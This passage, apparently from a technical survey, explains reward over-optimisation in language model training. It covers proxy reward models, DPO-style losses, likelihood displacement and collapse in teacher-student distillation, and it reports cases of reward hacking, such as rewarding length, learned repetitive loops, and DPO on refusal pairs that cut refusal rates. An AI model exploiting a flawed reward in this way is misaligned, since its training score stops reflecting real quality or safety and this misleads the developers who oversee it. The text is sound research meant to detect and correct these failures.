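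Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training against the proxy, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

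At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In the Flow-GRPO image experiments, a KL penalty did protect quality at the same training score.

### The same curve without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests DPO, IPO and SLiC for the same pattern. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the other response's by a fixed margin. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

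With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. The smallest models got worse almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses did at the same β, and at the largest size it showed little or no over-optimisation.

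Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold score. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match is evidence that the curves rise and fall in a similar way, not that the same mechanism produces them.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so both can fall by the same amount without changing the loss. Because all the probabilities must sum to one, other responses then become more likely. The subtraction that cancels the per-prompt constant therefore also removes the loss's control over the two responses' total probability.

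Suppose one labeller prefers the first of two responses, another prefers the second, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. Any policy that also gives them equal probabilities then minimises the DPO loss. It could give them 0.5 each, or 0.05 each and the remaining 0.9 to a third response that nobody has labelled. Poor coverage can therefore cause this problem even when labellers are evenly divided, not only when they are unanimous, as in the earlier example. With an explicit reward model, the KL penalty on the policy's own samples would again limit how much probability moves to the unlabelled response.

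This happened in a small network trained on one preference between two paths through a tree. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data.

### Likelihood displacement

The preferred response can lose probability even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The table compares two possible results of training on one pair with β = 1.

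| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Implicit reward gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, without displacement | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| After training, with displacement | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

Both results multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by five, so the loss is the same for both. With displacement, the preferred response is half as likely as before. This does little harm if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases.

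Some displacement is normal when the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only after the likelihood of those responses had fallen further.

Razin and colleagues showed that the probability can also shift to responses with the opposite meaning. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

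This can happen because of how a language model's last layer scores tokens. It multiplies the hidden state by each token's weight vector, and a DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two vectors share, including their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference.

Suppose that, along this direction, the vectors have the values −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Moving from "Never" towards "No" then also means moving towards "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, moving the hidden state by 0.5 changes them to 0.02, 0.65 and 0.33. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has more than doubled. (Real training also changes the weight vectors, which can offset part of the effect.)

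For longer responses, the hidden states along the text matter too. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues' analysis leads to a similarity score for each pair, which they call CHES:

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score predicts more displacement. When the researchers trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores, the preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

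#### Training on refusals that led to fewer refusals

The most worrying result came from an attempt to make two chat models safer. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred responses. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a small reward model chose the preferred one.

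After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused often, and in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the dispreferred refusal and can also lower that of the preferred one. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

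Fitting an explicit reward model to the same pairs would not have made either refusal less likely until RL began.

Three changes avoided the drop in refusals:

- Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.
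- Training on responses from a varied set of other models, labelled by people, caused no displacement.

Discarding 95% of a dataset is a major drawback, and these tests covered only refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

### Collapse in on-policy distillation

A teacher's probabilities can also make a bad reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a successful run and a failed one had equally smooth loss curves. The table describes the models' answers to problems from three years of the AIME competition.

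| | Accuracy (%) | Average length (thousand tokens) | Reached the length limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, after | 37.1 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4 | 8.2 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

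The failed student learned to write long, repetitive answers because Qwen3-4B scored them highly, even though Qwen3-4B almost never writes that way itself. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the average of log π_T(y_t | s_t) − log π(y_t | s_t), the quantity that distillation rewards. The top tenth contained more correct and shorter answers in the successful pairing, but in the failed one it was almost entirely wrong and had the most overlong and repetitive text.

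The formula may explain this. Averaged over the student's own choices in ordinary text, this quantity is negative, because it equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Once a text starts to loop, both models can predict the next token almost perfectly, so the quantity is close to zero. A loop can therefore score higher than a genuine but clumsy attempt at the problem, even if the teacher would almost never have started the loop.

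Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, showed the same bias. Removing the loss on answers that reached the length limit let the student recover, although only about a tenth of its answers then contributed to training. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. A student that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning never collapsed and reached 16.4%, partly because it started out stronger.

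In the successful runs, distillation made good answers more frequent but added no problems to those the student could already sometimes solve. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from the original R1-Distill-1.5B and found no AIME problem that only the distilled versions could solve. A reward applied to the student's own samples can strengthen good or bad habits, depending on which it scores higher.

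### When Direct-OPD's signal stops tracking accuracy

Direct-OPD subtracts the log-probability that the small model assigned before RL. This should remove most of the bonus for predictable loops, because the small model assigns them high probability both before and after RL. But the log-ratio can be large for tokens that both versions would almost never write. Raising a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 gives a log-ratio of 0.69, while raising it from one in a billion to one in a million gives 6.9.

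According to Feng and colleagues, if the KL penalty is too weak, the student can drift into text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, where the ratio of those probabilities is large but means little. This drift may be why a higher log-ratio sometimes went with lower accuracy. A penalty that is too strong keeps the student from following the useful part of the signal.

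The same drift may explain why training on longer responses lowered the student's accuracy. Those responses were also unnecessary, because a student trained on responses of only 2,000 tokens moved in the direction of the small model's RL throughout test responses of about 16,000 tokens.

Under the adaptive penalty, the average log-ratio settled near zero after an initial correction. Feng and colleagues think a persistently large average may mean that the student has left the region where the small model's judgment is informative. In an ordinary RL run, by contrast, developers would usually welcome a high average reward.

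### Warning signs and corrections

| | Explicit reward model with RL | DPO and similar losses | Log-ratio from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training exploits | Responses that the reward model overrates | The loss's indifference to unlabelled responses | Student text on which the teacher's scores mislead |
| What reveals it during training | The trained score rises while an independent score falls | Samples get worse, or preferred responses lose a lot of probability | Answers get longer or repeat, or the log-ratio grows without better accuracy |
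| What can correct it | New labels, a better reward model, earlier stopping | More distinct pairs, a supervised term, earlier stopping | Masking, a better starting student, shorter responses, an adjusted KL penalty |

Developers using an explicit reward model can plot its score against an independent one. But for DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs indicated which model wrote better summaries. Developers using DPO therefore have to generate text during training and judge it, which makes the method less convenient.

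Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. They conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. But on the Pluto prompt with β = 1, both methods have the same optimum, at which "Yes" is still the most likely answer. In such a case, the loss is misleading about which answer users will see, but the policy isn't over-optimised.

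Task accuracy can also mislead. The student that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' experiment ended more accurate than it started, so a developer watching only accuracy would have seen progress. The share of answers reaching the length limit showed the collapse much more clearly. Developers can run some checks before training, such as computing CHES scores for preference pairs or ranking a student's answers by the teacher's scores.

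*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that length is a common shortcut for both kinds of reward. Several variants of DPO correct for it, for example by subtracting a term for the difference in length between the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a correction and still found over-optimisation, so training exploited other features too.

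For explicit rewards, the most direct correction is to label the policy's new responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add b d log k to the gold score. In the earlier example, two rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 2.2 to about 3.8. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up.

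Another approach makes the reward model *pessimistic* to keep it from overrating unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with such a model, PPO did better without KL regularisation, although PPO needed it with an ordinary reward model.

Work on implicit rewards has also borrowed from RL. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) adds PPO-style limits on each update and a KL penalty to DPO, to make several passes through the data safe. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking when reasoning models later train online.

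Choosing a safe KL divergence in advance is also hard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak's location must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, so a limit that suits one dataset may be too loose for a smaller one.

### Comparing the two at equal pressure

To tell which kind of reward withstands more optimisation, we need a common measure of how hard each has been optimised, and KL divergence doesn't provide one. Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of 60,000 samples produces a divergence of only about 10, while RL needs a much larger divergence for a similar gain. When they compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike. Comparing a DPO policy and a PPO policy at the same divergence therefore doesn't ensure that their rewards have been optimised equally hard.

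*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO did worse than both DPO and RPO, a DPO variant with a supervised term, and attributes this to severe over-optimisation of the reward model. It treats DPO's over-optimisation as a different problem, overfitting to the training pairs. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, carefully tuned PPO beat DPO. The 2025 paper also compares whole training methods, so its result can't show which reward is more robust.

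A better test would freeze a DPO model's log-ratio and an explicit reward model fitted to the same pairs, then run the same optimiser against both until quality fell. Lin and colleagues came close to the first part when they used each reward to label new responses for Gemma-2B. But both policies finished better than they started, so the experiment doesn't show which reward would have failed first with further optimisation.
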